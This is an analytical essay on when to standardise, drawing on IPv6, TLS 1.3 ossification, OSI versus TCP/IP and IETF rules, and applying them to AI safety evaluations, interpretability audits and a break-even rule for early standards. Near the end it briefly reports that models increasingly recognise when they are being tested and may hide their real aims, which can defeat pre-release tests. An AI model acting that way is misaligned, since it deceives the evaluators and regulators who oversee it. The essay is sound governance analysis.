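Every device on the internet needs an address. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol published in 1981, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers saw that these would run out, and in December 1995 they published IPv6, which allows 2¹²⁸. More than 30 years later, on 28 March 2026, Google recorded over half of its users (50.10%) connecting over IPv6 for the first time (Ford, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, 2026). A year earlier, the figure was 46.33% (ThreatCluster, *IPv6 Traffic Surges to 50% for a Day, Highlighting Adoption Trends*, 2026). At that pace, the remaining users would take another 13 years to switch.

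Other measurements are lower. ThreatCluster reports 40.1% from Cloudflare, a large network company, and 43.13% from APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific. The network engineer Randy Bush objected that Google's number mainly reflects people watching YouTube. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, put IPv6 at only about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle where networks connect. Regions differ even more. SIDN's *IPv6 capability now past 50 per cent in APAC region as well* puts the share of users able to use IPv6 at 52% in North America and 4% in Africa.

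The delay fits the 1986 model well. A device that has only an IPv6 address can't communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address, so early adopters have to run both systems until nearly everyone else has switched. Meanwhile, engineers found a way to let a household or office share a single IPv4 address, which made the shortage bearable. Liebowitz and Margolis could fairly answer that each operator compared the price of upgrading with the price of sharing addresses and picked the cheaper. Whether or not the world switched too slowly, a committee that publishes a replacement can't assume that anyone will adopt it soon.

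An earlier change went much faster. The managers of ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, announced a date after which the old protocol would stop working, and on 1 January 1983 they moved the network's few hundred computers to the protocol family that includes IPv4. The network was small, and one authority could cut off anyone who refused to switch, but neither was true by 1995.

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, faced a different obstacle. Version 1.2 dates from August 2008. Work on version 1.3 began in 2014 and took 28 drafts, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 8446 in August 2018. The old rules already allowed for new versions. A browser would announce the highest version it supported, and a server that supported only an older one was supposed to reply with that version. But some servers broke off the connection when a browser announced a version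 they didn't support, as did some of the firewalls and filters that companies use to inspect traffic between users and the internet.

The designers of TLS 1.3 had to disguise it as TLS 1.2. The browser's original version field permanently carries the number for TLS 1.2, and the true version appears in a separate extension later in the message. Browsers can also make the opening exchange look like a resumed TLS 1.2 session by including a made-up session number and a message that no longer has any function. RFC 8446 reports that field measurements found many of the network devices between browsers and servers misbehaving when handling TLS 1.3 connections.

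Engineers call this "protocol ossification". The version field became frozen without any committee deciding it should be, because manufacturers built equipment around the messages they saw every day. New versions came out only once every several years, so nobody noticed the fault until it was widespread. Even explicit permission to change a standard may be worthless if nobody uses it, which is one reason to use a standard's extension points regularly.

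TLS 1.3 has since spread more easily than IPv6, because a browser and a server that both support it benefit immediately, whatever the rest of the internet uses.

### Where lock-in would come from in AI safety

A test for dangerous biological knowledge can identify a dangerous model even if only one developer runs it. There is still some network effect, because regulators want to compare results and every extra user helps find faults in the test. But a developer that adopts a newer test can still sell to all its customers, so the trap in the two-firm example should be weaker for safety standards than for telephones or internet addresses.

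Conflicts of interest are likely to be a bigger obstacle than poor coordination. In Farrell and Saloner's model, the keen firms all want the new standard and need only to be assured that the others will switch. But a stricter safety test mostly protects people other than the developer that pays for it, so every developer may prefer the obsolete test even if each knows what the others will do. More committee discussion won't change that preference. A regulator could still require the switch by setting a date for it, as ARPANET's managers did.

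Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) wrote that less is known about path dependence outside markets, so evidence from markets may not settle how far such standards lock in. The closest historical parallel may be Britain's small coal wagons, which stayed in use until the middle of the twentieth century. The lesson for AI is that regulation helped keep them in use. Peter Scott's research, summarised by Puffert, suggests that larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and nineteenth-century regulations meant to protect those owners required the railways to carry the wagons at set rates or pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large proportion of the fleet. The small wagons disappeared only after the state took over both industries following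 the Second World War. The size of the loss is in dispute, because another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as suited to small deliveries.

**Legal references.** A law that names a dated edition of a standard keeps that edition in use until someone changes the law. In the European Union, a firm that adopts a revised harmonised standard before the Commission cites it may have less legal protection than one that keeps the older text. Court decisions can also make a standard harder to change. Farrell and Klemperer describe work by Kahan and Klausner, who argue that legal forms become more valuable once litigation has clarified them, though other scholars question the evidence. A developer's lawyers would have a similar reason to prefer a test that a judge has already accepted as reasonable care.

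Certificates make a standard harder to change because customers write them into contracts and holders expect them to last. When ISO and IEC revised their information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, in October 2022, certified organisations had until 31 October 2025 to move to the new edition. Three years is reasonable for office security, but if AI ability doubles every four months, it would double nine times in that period.

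**Auditors' skills.** Auditors are probably harder to convert to a new standard than test software, just as typists were harder to convert than typewriters. A programmer may be able to rewrite a test in weeks, but the people who interpret its results need new training, and their employers need new checklists and forms. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares the channels and codes organisations use to share information to durable capital equipment. An inspection agency can't function without these channels and codes, so it will be reluctant to replace them.

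Most AI tests are software, which is much cheaper to replace than railway track. Those that need secure computing facilities, laboratories or confidential questions written by specialists are harder to replace. Old results also make people reluctant to change a test, because a regulator with three years of scores loses its trend line unless someone runs both versions for a time.

A standard can be hard to change when firms profit from its current text. Certification companies, training providers and sellers of compliance software earn money from that text, and developers whose models already pass have an advantage over those that would have to start again. These firms also have the strongest motive to pay for experts to sit on the standards committee. A patent on the required method would give its owner another reason to oppose a replacement.

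### Signs a committee can check

Lock-in does harm only if the clause becomes outdated. A definition of "incident" may appear in hundreds of laws and contracts without causing trouble, because definitions of this kind age slowly. The clauses to worry about are those that will become outdated quickly but be hard to remove, such as a named set of tasks that a regulator intends to cite by edition number. Before publication, a committee can ask regulators, buyers and testing firms how they plan to use the standard. After publication, it should count the actual uses every year, since a standard is easiest to change while few people rely on it.

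- **References to a dated edition.** The committee should list the laws, licences and public contracts that name the document and note how long each would take to change. The slowest one sets the pace.
- **Certificates in force.** Both the number and the latest expiry date matter. If certificates run for three years and the clause is likely to last one, some holders will spend two years certified to an obsolete requirement.
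- **Retraining time.** Testing firms can estimate how many hours an auditor would need to learn a replacement. Together with fees and new equipment, this gives the switching cost that a committee needs when it weighs fixing early against waiting.
- **The position of the first firm to switch.** If it would have to run the old and new tests side by side until everyone else moved, as IPv6 adopters did, few will volunteer.
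- **Concentration.** A few large providers can move a whole market. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that more than half of measured website hosts now offer IPv6, and that this depends heavily on major hosting and cloud companies. Frontier AI has few developers, which should make a change easier to arrange, but it also means that one or two of them can hold it up.
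- **Votes that depend on the old text.** Since just over a quarter of the votes can defeat an ISO or IEC draft at the enquiry stage, the committee should know how many national delegations rely on experts whose employers sell services based on the current edition.
- **Workarounds.** Address sharing kept IPv4 usable and reduced the pressure to leave it. If developers start adding private tests to make up for a weak official one, the official one may survive for longer than it should.
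- **Rejection of harmless changes.** The committee can send regulators, buyers and auditors a sample report with a new field or an unfamiliar test name, in a form the standard already permits. If their software or purchasing forms reject it, the standard has begun to harden in the same way as TLS.

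## Checking whether the technical knowledge is settled enough

If a clause will be hard to replace, the committee needs to be fairly sure of its content before fixing it. Network engineers have a popular picture of when knowledge is settled enough to standardize, and written rules for testing whether it is, which are more useful for AI.

### The two elephants

In the textbook *Computer Networks*, Tanenbaum, Feamster and Wetherall (2020) advise writing standards after the first burst of research on a new subject has subsided and before companies invest billions of dollars in it. A committee that writes earlier may misunderstand the subject and produce a bad standard. If it writes later, companies will probably ignore the standard because they have already invested in different ways of doing things. The textbook calls the burst of research and the burst of investment "elephants", and warns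 that if the two come close together, they may crush the people writing the standard.

The textbook credits this "apocalypse of the two elephants" to David Clark, the internet's chief protocol architect for most of the 1980s. Clark's web page, *David Clark*, lists the phrase under "Oddities" with the comment "I never said that". Clark did talk about elephants at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in July 1992, but Bradner (2006), in *Internet architecture*, recalls them as "distant elephants", meaning problems such as security and addressing that engineers needed to face. *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (Russell, 2014) gives the talk's alternative title as "Apocalypse Now", so somebody may have combined the title and the elephants into a theory that Clark never proposed. The picture is a sketch, and the textbook offers no measurements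 to support it.

The advice amounts to a condition on dates. Let *K* be the day the research settles and *M* the day companies commit serious money. A committee with drafting time *D* can start at *K* and publish before *M* only if

*M* − *K* > *D*

For many AI safety questions, *M* came before *K*, so *M* − *K* is negative and no starting date avoids both mistakes. The companies that spend the most on AI also do much of the research, and they sell models whose behaviour they can't fully explain. The textbook's only guidance for this case is its warning about getting crushed. The trough may never come, so a committee that waits for it may never start work.

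A committee can still ask separately whether companies have already committed themselves and whether the technical knowledge is settled. It can answer the first question by counting the installed base. The second needs its own evidence, and the answer varies from clause to clause. For example, engineers know far more about protecting a file from theft than about reading a model's aims from its internal workings.

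### OSI and TCP/IP

The textbook's example of bad timing is Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), an attempt to give the world's computers a single set of networking standards. It lost to TCP/IP, the protocols that run the internet. The historian Andrew Russell tells the story in *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013).

In 1975, before OSI existed, an international group of researchers under Vint Cerf proposed a standard for sending data in independent packets, or datagrams. Their design was closely related to the one that eventually won. Telephone engineers dominated the responsible international standards body, and they rejected the proposal as untested and too risky. They preferred "virtual circuits", which imitated telephone calls, and published a standard for those in 1976. Their doubts may have been sincere, but the telephone monopolies also had revenues to protect. When a committee member objects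 that it is too early to set a standard, the others should ask what evidence would change that member's mind.

Cerf joined Robert Kahn at ARPA, the US defence research agency, where they directed a small community of contractors in developing TCP/IP. Many of the other researchers joined a new ISO committee, which the British computer industry had proposed in 1977. Dozens of delegates from ten countries came to its first full meeting in 1978. Its chairman, Charles Bachman, began with a reference model that divided networking into seven layers and left each layer's protocols for later. When the supporters of datagrams and of virtual circuits could not agree, the committee included both, which made OSI larger and more complex. Russell says the model was published as an international standard in 1984, although the timeline beside the article gives May 1983.

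IBM, Honeywell and Digital Equipment invested heavily in OSI, and governments across Europe, North America and Asia supported it. Even the US Defense Department, which had paid for TCP/IP, accepted a 1985 recommendation to move to OSI. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to use OSI in all computers they bought after August 1990.

Meanwhile, people were using TCP/IP. ARPA had paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix, and its own contractors had used it since the ARPANET switched to it in 1983. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI supporter, received a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" The US government dropped its OSI mandate in 1994, as Peter Salus notes in his review of the book *The Elements of Networking Style* for Cisco, and work on OSI dwindled soon afterwards.

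Tanenbaum and colleagues think OSI came too late. Universities already relied on TCP/IP, so manufacturers didn't want to support a second system until they had to, and each waited for the others to go first. This is the excess inertia of the two-firm example. But the two projects had started at about the same time. John Quarterman, whom Salus quotes, blames OSI's committees for writing specifications before anyone had built the products, so "specification took forever and implementation never happened, except for bits and pieces". On this account, the committees made design choices too early, before they had enough experience of using the result, and finished too late, when their potential users already had experience of another system.

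Other explanations have less to do with timing. One is cost, since anyone could implement TCP/IP for free, while equipment makers had to buy OSI's standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. Another is complexity, since Tanenbaum and colleagues describe the OSI protocols as hard to implement and the first products as huge and slow. The University of Cambridge's *OSI* disputes part of this, arguing that OSI's transport protocol could be almost exactly as efficient as TCP/IP when it ran over datagrams, and that some implementations were. It is also hard to tell whether an early product works badly because of its specification or because of how it was built.

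Russell emphasizes politics most. Any interested party could join the design process, so commercial rivals fought over it, and IBM's delegates skilfully steered the discussion to suit the company. Even the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply" drew complaints.

Politics and complexity contributed to OSI's bad timing, since the quarrels slowed the drafting and the compromises made the products harder to build. Cost is a more independent cause, because free software might well have beaten OSI even if OSI had arrived five years earlier. One case can't show how much each cause contributed, so OSI is poor evidence for a general law about troughs. It is better evidence that official support can't make up for a lack of good working products. Government money helped TCP/IP too, but it paid for software that people could run.

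OSI's seven-layer model did last, and according to the Cambridge critique it is a major success as a reference for comparing networks. OSI's vocabulary has lasted better than its methods, as is also true of AI standards.

### The IETF's rules of evidence

In his 1992 talk, Clark summed up how the IETF worked as "rough consensus and running code." The IETF later wrote this preference into RFC 2026, its October 1996 process rules, under which an Internet Standard should have "multiple, independent, and interoperable implementations" and substantial experience of using them.

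Under those rules, a specification started as a Proposed Standard. To become a Draft Standard, it needed a report documenting that at least two implementations built from different code worked together. It then had to be widely used to become a full Standard. RFC 6410, *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011), merged the upper two levels into a single level, Internet Standard. It also dropped the formal report, because widespread use of several implementations already shows that they work together.

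Housley and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of specifications never left the entry level and that "very few" had advanced in the previous decade, though they gave no count. The 1996 rules also required annual reviews of specifications stuck below the top level. Nobody had carried out these reviews, and Housley and colleagues abolished the requirement after seeing no ill effects. Salz and Bradner (2026) keep the two levels in *The Internet Standards Process*, a June draft of new rules, and still don't usually require any implementation for a Proposed Standard. The IETF's steering group may ask for one if the specification affects the internet's core protocols.

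Much of the internet therefore runs on specifications that never passed the IETF's test of maturity. Networking can tolerate this because people notice when a faulty protocol fails to connect. ACM Queue's *Time and Place for Standards* contrasts TCP/IP with SQL, the database language, and Posix, a standard for Unix-like operating systems. According to the article, SQL and Posix did not provide for testing whether products worked together, and became little more than "meaningless check-box requirements".

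An AI safety standard is closer to SQL in this respect. If its test is faulty, dangerous models pass and nothing visibly breaks. A committee should insist on evidence that the test works before regulators and buyers rely on the text. The IETF's record suggests that few people will do the extra work to advance a specification once firms can use it at the entry level.

### A readiness test for AI

A safety evaluation is ready for a standard when independent teams have repeated it on several models with matching results, and those results have predicted how the models behave in use. The table adapts the IETF's conditions to make these criteria more precise.

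| Condition for an Internet Standard | Counterpart for an AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| At least two independent implementations that work together | At least two teams, using separate code, reach the same verdicts on several models |
| Widespread deployment and successful experience in use | Results have predicted what the models did in use |
| No known errors that would make a new implementation fail | A new team can run the evaluation from the text alone, without asking its authors |
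| No unused features that greatly increase complexity | No compulsory measurement that has never affected a decision |
| If the technology needs a licence, two separate successes in obtaining one | Two outside teams have obtained the model access and confidential questions they need |

Separate code matters because teams that share software also share its bugs. Several models are needed because a test designed around one developer's model may not work on another's.

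Agreement can look better than it is when most models pass. Suppose two laboratories test the same 20 models and each fails two of them. One fails models 1 and 2, and the other fails models 1 and 3. They agree on 18 of the 20, or 90%, but of the three models that either laboratory failed, they agree on only one. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

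Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.9, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each laboratory had picked its two failures at random, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The committee should choose the value it requires before it sees any results. It should also include deliberately unsafe models in the trial so that there are enough failures to compare.

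Even perfect agreement between laboratories doesn't show that a test is good, since they can make the same mistake. For common faults, such as giving in to a rephrased request, the committee can compare test scores with what developers find in their logs after release. Rare faults are much harder to check. If a model's chance of a fault is *p* each time, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So anyone who wants to be 95% confident that a fault occurs less than once in a million uses has to observe about three million uses without seeing it.

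Evaluators cannot wait for attacks to validate a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, so they need a substitute. They could run a trial in which volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, some with the model's help and some without. Standards writers should then claim only that the test predicts performance in such trials.

These checks take months, and AI models may reach near-maximum scores on a named set of tasks in the meantime. The committee can instead test the procedure by asking two teams to write their own tasks from the same instructions and checking whether they reach the same verdicts.

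### Reporting, security and dangerous abilities

**Incident reporting** is the easiest candidate to judge because it depends very little on AI science. In a test that could take only weeks, the committee can give two groups the same 50 descriptions of real events and ask which ones count as incidents and how serious each was. The groups will probably agree about dates, systems and model versions, and disagree about near misses and degrees of severity. If so, the committee can fix the basic fields now and keep working on the severity scale. Agreed fields may still be useless, but experience with the form should show whether the reports help anyone spot a repeated fault.

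Technical knowledge about **protecting model weights** is only partly settled. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Access controls, encryption and logging have been used in computer security for decades, so a committee can draw on settled practice. Two auditors can check independently whether a developer has installed these controls. It is much harder to show that they would stop a well-funded government. Two teams of hired attackers may find different ways in, and if both fail, a third might still succeed. A standard can reasonably require the controls now, but it should not be used to certify that a developer is safe from the strongest attackers.

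**Dangerous-capability tests** ask whether a model could help someone to do serious harm, for example by building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − 0.95*ᵏ*

The success rate is 5% for one attempt and 92% for fifty. Two competent teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model just because one had the budget for more attempts. Better tools and prompts also raise the success rate, so an unsuccessful test shows only that these testers didn't get the model to produce the behavior.

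A model's success at a task is easier to confirm than a failure, because another team can repeat the steps that worked. Teams may agree on which of two models is more capable long before they agree on whether either has crossed a threshold. Similarly, METR's data are a better guide to the pace of progress than to any one model's exact time horizon. For now, a committee has good grounds to standardise how testers report their work, including the model version, tools, number of attempts and money spent. A common pass mark requires different teams to get matching results first, especially for the models that pass.

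### The dispute over interpretability guidelines

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the algorithms inside it. If this worked reliably, a safety standard could cover what a model computes as well as what it does. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls for the field to start developing shared guidelines for auditing its experiments.

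Their opening example shows that the field is far from passing the readiness test. Two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that they couldn't be compared because their experimental methods differed.

One widely used method, activation patching, shows how small choices can change a result. Researchers run a model on a normal prompt and on an altered one that makes it answer incorrectly. They then copy the internal activity of one component from the normal run into the altered run. If this restores the right answer, they infer that the component helps to produce it, but they have to choose how to measure whether the answer has been restored.

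Suppose a medical model scores three possible answers: "urgent", "not urgent" and "unclear". In the altered run the scores are 1, 1 and 3, which the model's usual formula converts into probabilities of about 11%, 11% and 79%. Patching a component changes the scores to 1, 1 and 0, which raises the probabilities of "urgent" and "not urgent" to about 42% each. The patch only lowered the score for "unclear". The scores for "urgent" and "not urgent" are still equal, so the component did not help the model distinguish urgent cases from non-urgent ones. Someone who looked only at the probability of "urgent" would wrongly conclude that it did. Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary audit of a heart-attack detector in which a similar mistake invalidates the main finding, although the rest of the experiment was sound.

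They also answer the main objections to their proposal, including that it is too early because the field is young and formal rules could restrict its methods and discourage exploration. They reply that drafting can start with open discussion and evolving texts, without imposing a finished framework. This process will show where researchers disagree and record their arguments. They argue that if the field waits, it may grow too large and varied to organise. They add that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice.

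This is a good argument for drafting a standard, because drafting it and fixing it are separate decisions. But people may start to rely on the draft anyway, as equipment makers relied on the messages they happened to see in TLS. To guard against this, the IETF makes its working drafts valid for at most six months, and each one carries a notice that it is inappropriate to cite it except as work in progress. An interpretability draft could carry the same notice and the same six-month limit.

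Another objection is that techniques change so fast that guidelines for any one of them will soon be useless. Lan and colleagues answer that general approaches such as activation patching will last, much as good programming practice has outlived particular software tools. They may be right, but a method can stay in use for years while its users still disagree about how to interpret the results.

A deeper obstacle to matching results is that several explanations of a model's internal workings may fit the same behaviour equally well, as work cited by Lan and colleagues argues. Two careful teams could then disagree permanently without either making a mistake. A committee would do better to compare the predictions that follow from each explanation, such as what the model will do if someone disables a given component.

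Researchers have the means to test interpretability methods properly. InterpBench is a collection of 86 small networks whose internal mechanisms researchers already know, so independent teams can check whether a method finds the right mechanism. They can also run the method on networks with random weights, where there is nothing to find. Automated labelling has failed this kind of check by producing plausible descriptions of features in untrained models.

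Until a method passes such trials, a standard shouldn't let a developer use it as proof that a model is safe. Reporting rules can come sooner. In 2001, biologists agreed on the minimum information researchers should publish about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, so that others could interpret and repeat it. An equivalent for interpretability would cover the model version, data, code, random seeds and choice of measure. With those details, readers of the two contradictory studies could have seen much sooner that the methods differed.

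## Weighing the cost of waiting against the cost of fixing too early

Few AI safety clauses will pass every readiness check, so a committee often has to choose between fixing a clause it has doubts about and leaving systems without one while it learns more. It can compare the two options with a short calculation using rough numbers.

### A break-even rule

Let *b* be the harm that a standard fixed now would prevent each year, minus the cost of complying with it. Let *T* be the number of years the committee would otherwise wait, and *p* the chance that its early choice proves wrong. If the choice is wrong, users can switch to the right standard at a cost *S*, or keep the wrong one and accept a loss *L* from weaker protection in later years. They should switch if *S* is less than *L*.

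Let *B* be the value of having the right standard from year *T* onwards. A committee that waits gets *B*. A committee that fixes the standard now can expect

*bT* + *B* − *p* × min(*S*, *L*)

where min(*S*, *L*) is the smaller of the two costs. *B* is the same in both cases, so the committee doesn't need to estimate it. It should fix the standard now if

*bT* > *p* × min(*S*, *L*)

Suppose a committee can fix a test now or wait 18 months. The test would give protection worth $10 million a year, but there is a 60% chance that it is the wrong choice, in which case switching to another test would cost $40 million and keeping it would cost $50 million. Fixing the test now gains $15 million (10 × 1.5) and has an expected cost of $24 million (0.6 × 40, because switching costs less than keeping the wrong test), so the committee should wait. If a better structure, such as a separate document for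 the test tasks, cuts the switching cost to $20 million, the expected cost falls to $12 million and the committee should fix the test now. The committee therefore has to decide on timing and structure together.

The better structure lowers the expected cost by $12 million, but it is worth only $3 million to this committee because the committee could have avoided that cost by waiting. The committee shouldn't spend more than $3 million on the restructuring.

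The committee will have to guess these numbers, though the switching cost is easier to estimate if it has already counted certificates, legal references and retraining hours. It can then calculate how far the least certain number would have to move to change the decision. With the original figures, waiting stops being the better choice if *p* falls below 0.375 or the wait exceeds 2.4 years. Members who disagree over whether *p* is 0.5 or 0.8 don't need to resolve this, because waiting is the better choice at either value.

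The rule ignores discounting, which matters little over 18 months. It also assumes that waiting reveals the right choice, that someone will arrange the switch when switching is cheaper, and that firms build nothing of their own in the meantime. The last assumption failed for OSI, because its potential users had installed TCP/IP by the time OSI was ready. If developers build private tests while they wait, and moving to the official test later would cost 10, fixing now avoids that cost. The original example then becomes 25 against 24, slightly in favour of fixing now.

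If the test saturates after a year, the clause provides protection worth 10 instead of 15 before its replacement arrives. That is less than the expected cost of 12, so the committee should wait even with the better structure.

### False assurance and slow learning

A wrong standard can be worse than none if regulators or buyers trust it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, warned that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested. Tests before release could therefore miss dangerous abilities. If a standard relied on such tests, officials might clear a model they would otherwise have examined more closely.

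The yearly protection *b* is the average effect of right and wrong choices, weighted by probability. Suppose the right test gives protection worth 20 a year and a wrong one does harm worth 5 a year. With *p* at 0.6, *b* is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 5, so 18 months of protection are worth 7.5. The committee should wait even if switching costs 20. If a wrong test does harm worth 15 a year, *b* is −1, and fixing the test now is a mistake even if switching is free.

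Waiting may also teach the committee very little. Let *r* be the chance that the wait reveals the right choice. If it doesn't, the committee has the same chance of error as before, and suppose a mistake would cost just as much. Waiting then avoids only a fraction *r* of the expected cost, so the committee should fix now if

*bT* > *r* × *p* × min(*S*, *L*)

With *r* at one half, the original 24 becomes 12, and the committee should fix the test now. Members who want to wait should therefore be able to say what trial, data or research result they expect, and when. *T* may also include months when members hold out for their preferred text, and the committee may learn nothing in that time. The economist Timothy Simcoe has modelled this stopping problem.

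### Option value and irreversible harm

Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. In the basic rule, it is *p* × min(*S*, *L*), the expected cost that waiting avoids. The table shows how option value changes with the switching cost *S* when *p* is 0.6, *L* is 50 and waiting gives up protection worth 15.

| Switching cost | Option value of waiting | Better choice |
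|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Fix now |
| 20 | 12 | Fix now |
| 40 | 24 | Wait |
| 50 | 30 | Wait |
| 100 | 30 | Wait |

Above 50, a higher switching cost makes no difference, because users would keep the wrong standard anyway.

The idea comes from environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied irreversible decisions. Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Suppose the road would bring benefits worth 60, and the forest will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. A planner who decides now, using the forest's average value of 50, builds the road for an expected gain of 10. If the planner waits to learn the forest's value, they build only if it is worthless, which raises the expected gain to 30, half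 of 60. Waiting is therefore worth an extra 20, minus any loss from the delay.

Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value", which is zero if the delay yields no new information. Hanemann (*Information and the concept of option value*, 1989) showed that for an all-or-nothing choice, quasi-option value can't exceed the value of information in the whole decision.

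A committee can also fix only part of a standard, and the theory is less clear about how much to fix than about whether to fix anything at all. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail if people strongly prefer steady benefits from year to year.

Harm during the wait can be irreversible too. Developers can't recall a model's weights once they have published them, and no later standard will bring back people killed in an attack. Let *H* be the damage from such a disaster, and *q* the amount by which the standard would lower its probability during the wait. If *b* covers only ordinary harm, the rule becomes

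*bT* + *qH* > *p* × min(*S*, *L*)

In the original example, *qH* must exceed $9 million to reverse the decision to wait. For a disaster costing $10 billion, *q* must exceed 0.09 percentage points. If the standard would prevent one such disaster in ten, the risk of a disaster over those 18 months must exceed 0.9%.

This precautionary argument for acting early depends on the standard working. A useless test has a *q* of zero, so even a very large *H* is no reason to adopt it.

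Some protection also takes years to build. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) discussed loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Preparing for a substantial risk of this kind would require work on safety research, evaluation and governance. If progress is extremely rapid and models commonly hide their real aims, waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time for this work.

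### What the published models add

The break-even rule assumes that the committee acts as a single decision-maker and that the standard's quality is given. Three published models show what can happen when firms choose for themselves, when a standard affects research, and when people can change parts of the standard separately.

*Standardization and Experimentation* (Choi, 1994) models two users choosing between two incompatible technologies over two periods. Nobody knows how good a technology is until someone has used it. If both users choose the same one at the start, they benefit from compatibility immediately but never learn about the other. If they try different ones, they learn about both, and each then decides whether to switch.

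Let *n* be the benefit to each user when both use the same technology, and *s* the cost of switching. The user with the worse technology switches only if the gap in quality is larger than *s* − *n*. But switching also gives *n* to the other user, so it makes the pair better off overall whenever the gap is larger than *s* − 2*n*. If *n* is 2, *s* is 7 and the gap is 4, switching would leave the pair better off by 1 but the switcher worse off by 1, so the user doesn't switch.

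Users therefore standardise too rarely after experiments and, because they foresee this, too often before them. If a regulator could credibly promise to order the switch once the results were in, users would have less reason to standardise early.

Choi also worked out when experiments are worthwhile. Suppose each technology is equally likely to have high quality *v*ₕ or low quality *v*ₗ, and let *ρ* be the correlation between them. If the difference is large enough to make a user switch, each user's expected gain from experimenting, without discounting, is

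−*n* + (1 − *ρ*)(*v*ₕ − *v*ₗ − *s*)/4 − (1 + *ρ*)*n*/2

The first term is the compatibility lost during the experiment. The second is the expected benefit of finding a better technology, and the third is the compatibility lost afterwards if both prove equally good or bad and nobody switches. With *n* = 1, *s* = 12 and a quality difference of 20, experimenting gains 0.5 if the qualities are unrelated and loses 0.75 if their correlation is 0.5. A committee therefore learns more from trying two safety tests that could fail for different reasons than from trying two that a model could fool in the same way.

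Choi's model is limited by its assumptions that one trial removes all uncertainty, that the two technologies look equally promising at the start, and that agreeing on a standard early costs nothing. A trial of an AI test would leave some doubt, so experimenting would be less valuable than the formula implies.

**Research after a common standard.** *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (Cabral and Salant, 2009) models how an early standard affects research. Two firms start with technology at a low level and can pay for a chance of reaching a higher one. Research with probability *x* of success costs *x*²/2. Once the firms agree on a common standard, it is permanent, and both share any improvement that either makes.

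Each firm is then tempted to leave the research to the other. Suppose an improvement would be worth 1 to each firm. If the firms choose their research separately, each pays for a 1/2 chance of success. Both would do better if each paid for a 2/3 chance, which would raise the chance of at least one success from 3/4 to 8/9. With separate standards, each firm has more reason to do research, because the firm with the better standard can bargain for more than half of the gain when they later agree on a common standard.

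In Cabral and Salant's model, two firms put off agreeing on a common standard until one of them makes an improvement, if being incompatible costs them little in the short run and the leader earns only slightly more than the follower. The firms wait even though a common standard would always raise their current profits and bargaining is free. The delay is also best for society if incompatibility harms consumers little.

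Cabral and Salant use mobile telephony as their example. The European Union required a single second-generation standard, GSM, while the United States let operators choose and at one point had four technologies with almost national coverage. They challenged the common view that Europe's choice was clearly better, but said that neither theory nor statistical evidence settled the question. They accepted that a required standard could help consumers if incompatibility hurt them a lot and firms' profits were a poor guide to consumer welfare.

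That exception fits AI safety, because the people at risk are often not the developer's customers. The warning about research still applies if a standard names one safeguard and everyone shares the improvements, because a developer has less reason to look for a better safeguard if it would have to give it to its competitors.

In *The Real Options Approach to Standardization* (2001), Gaynor and Bradner compared a standard to a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. They argued that designers should start with a simple standard made of separate parts, then add or replace parts as they learn what users want.

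Their estimate of the benefit comes from Baldwin and Clark's book *Design Rules*. A system with *j* parts is worth √*j* times as much as the same system in one piece, ignoring the cost of dividing it. Suppose a redesign changes the value of an undivided system by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of *σ*. If the designer can reject a bad result, the redesign is worth about 0.4*σ*. With *j* equal and independent parts, the change in each part's value has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*j*. The designer keeps only the parts that improved, so the total is *j* × 0.4*σ*/√*j*, or √*j* × 0.4*σ*. Four parts double the value of the redesign, and nine triple it.

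Developing a standard in stages adds a decision at each step about whether to continue. The first internet specification for email was four pages long. By 2001 the main specification had grown to 46 pages, with over 100 more pages for attachments and other extensions. X.400, OSI's rival email standard, began with many more features, but users largely ignored it.

The theory covers uncertainty about what users want and deliberately leaves out uncertainty about the technology. It also relies on users, or firms negotiating among themselves, to pick the best version. The case for replaceable parts applies to AI, but a developer may prefer whichever safety test its model passes, so someone other than the developer has to decide which parts to replace.

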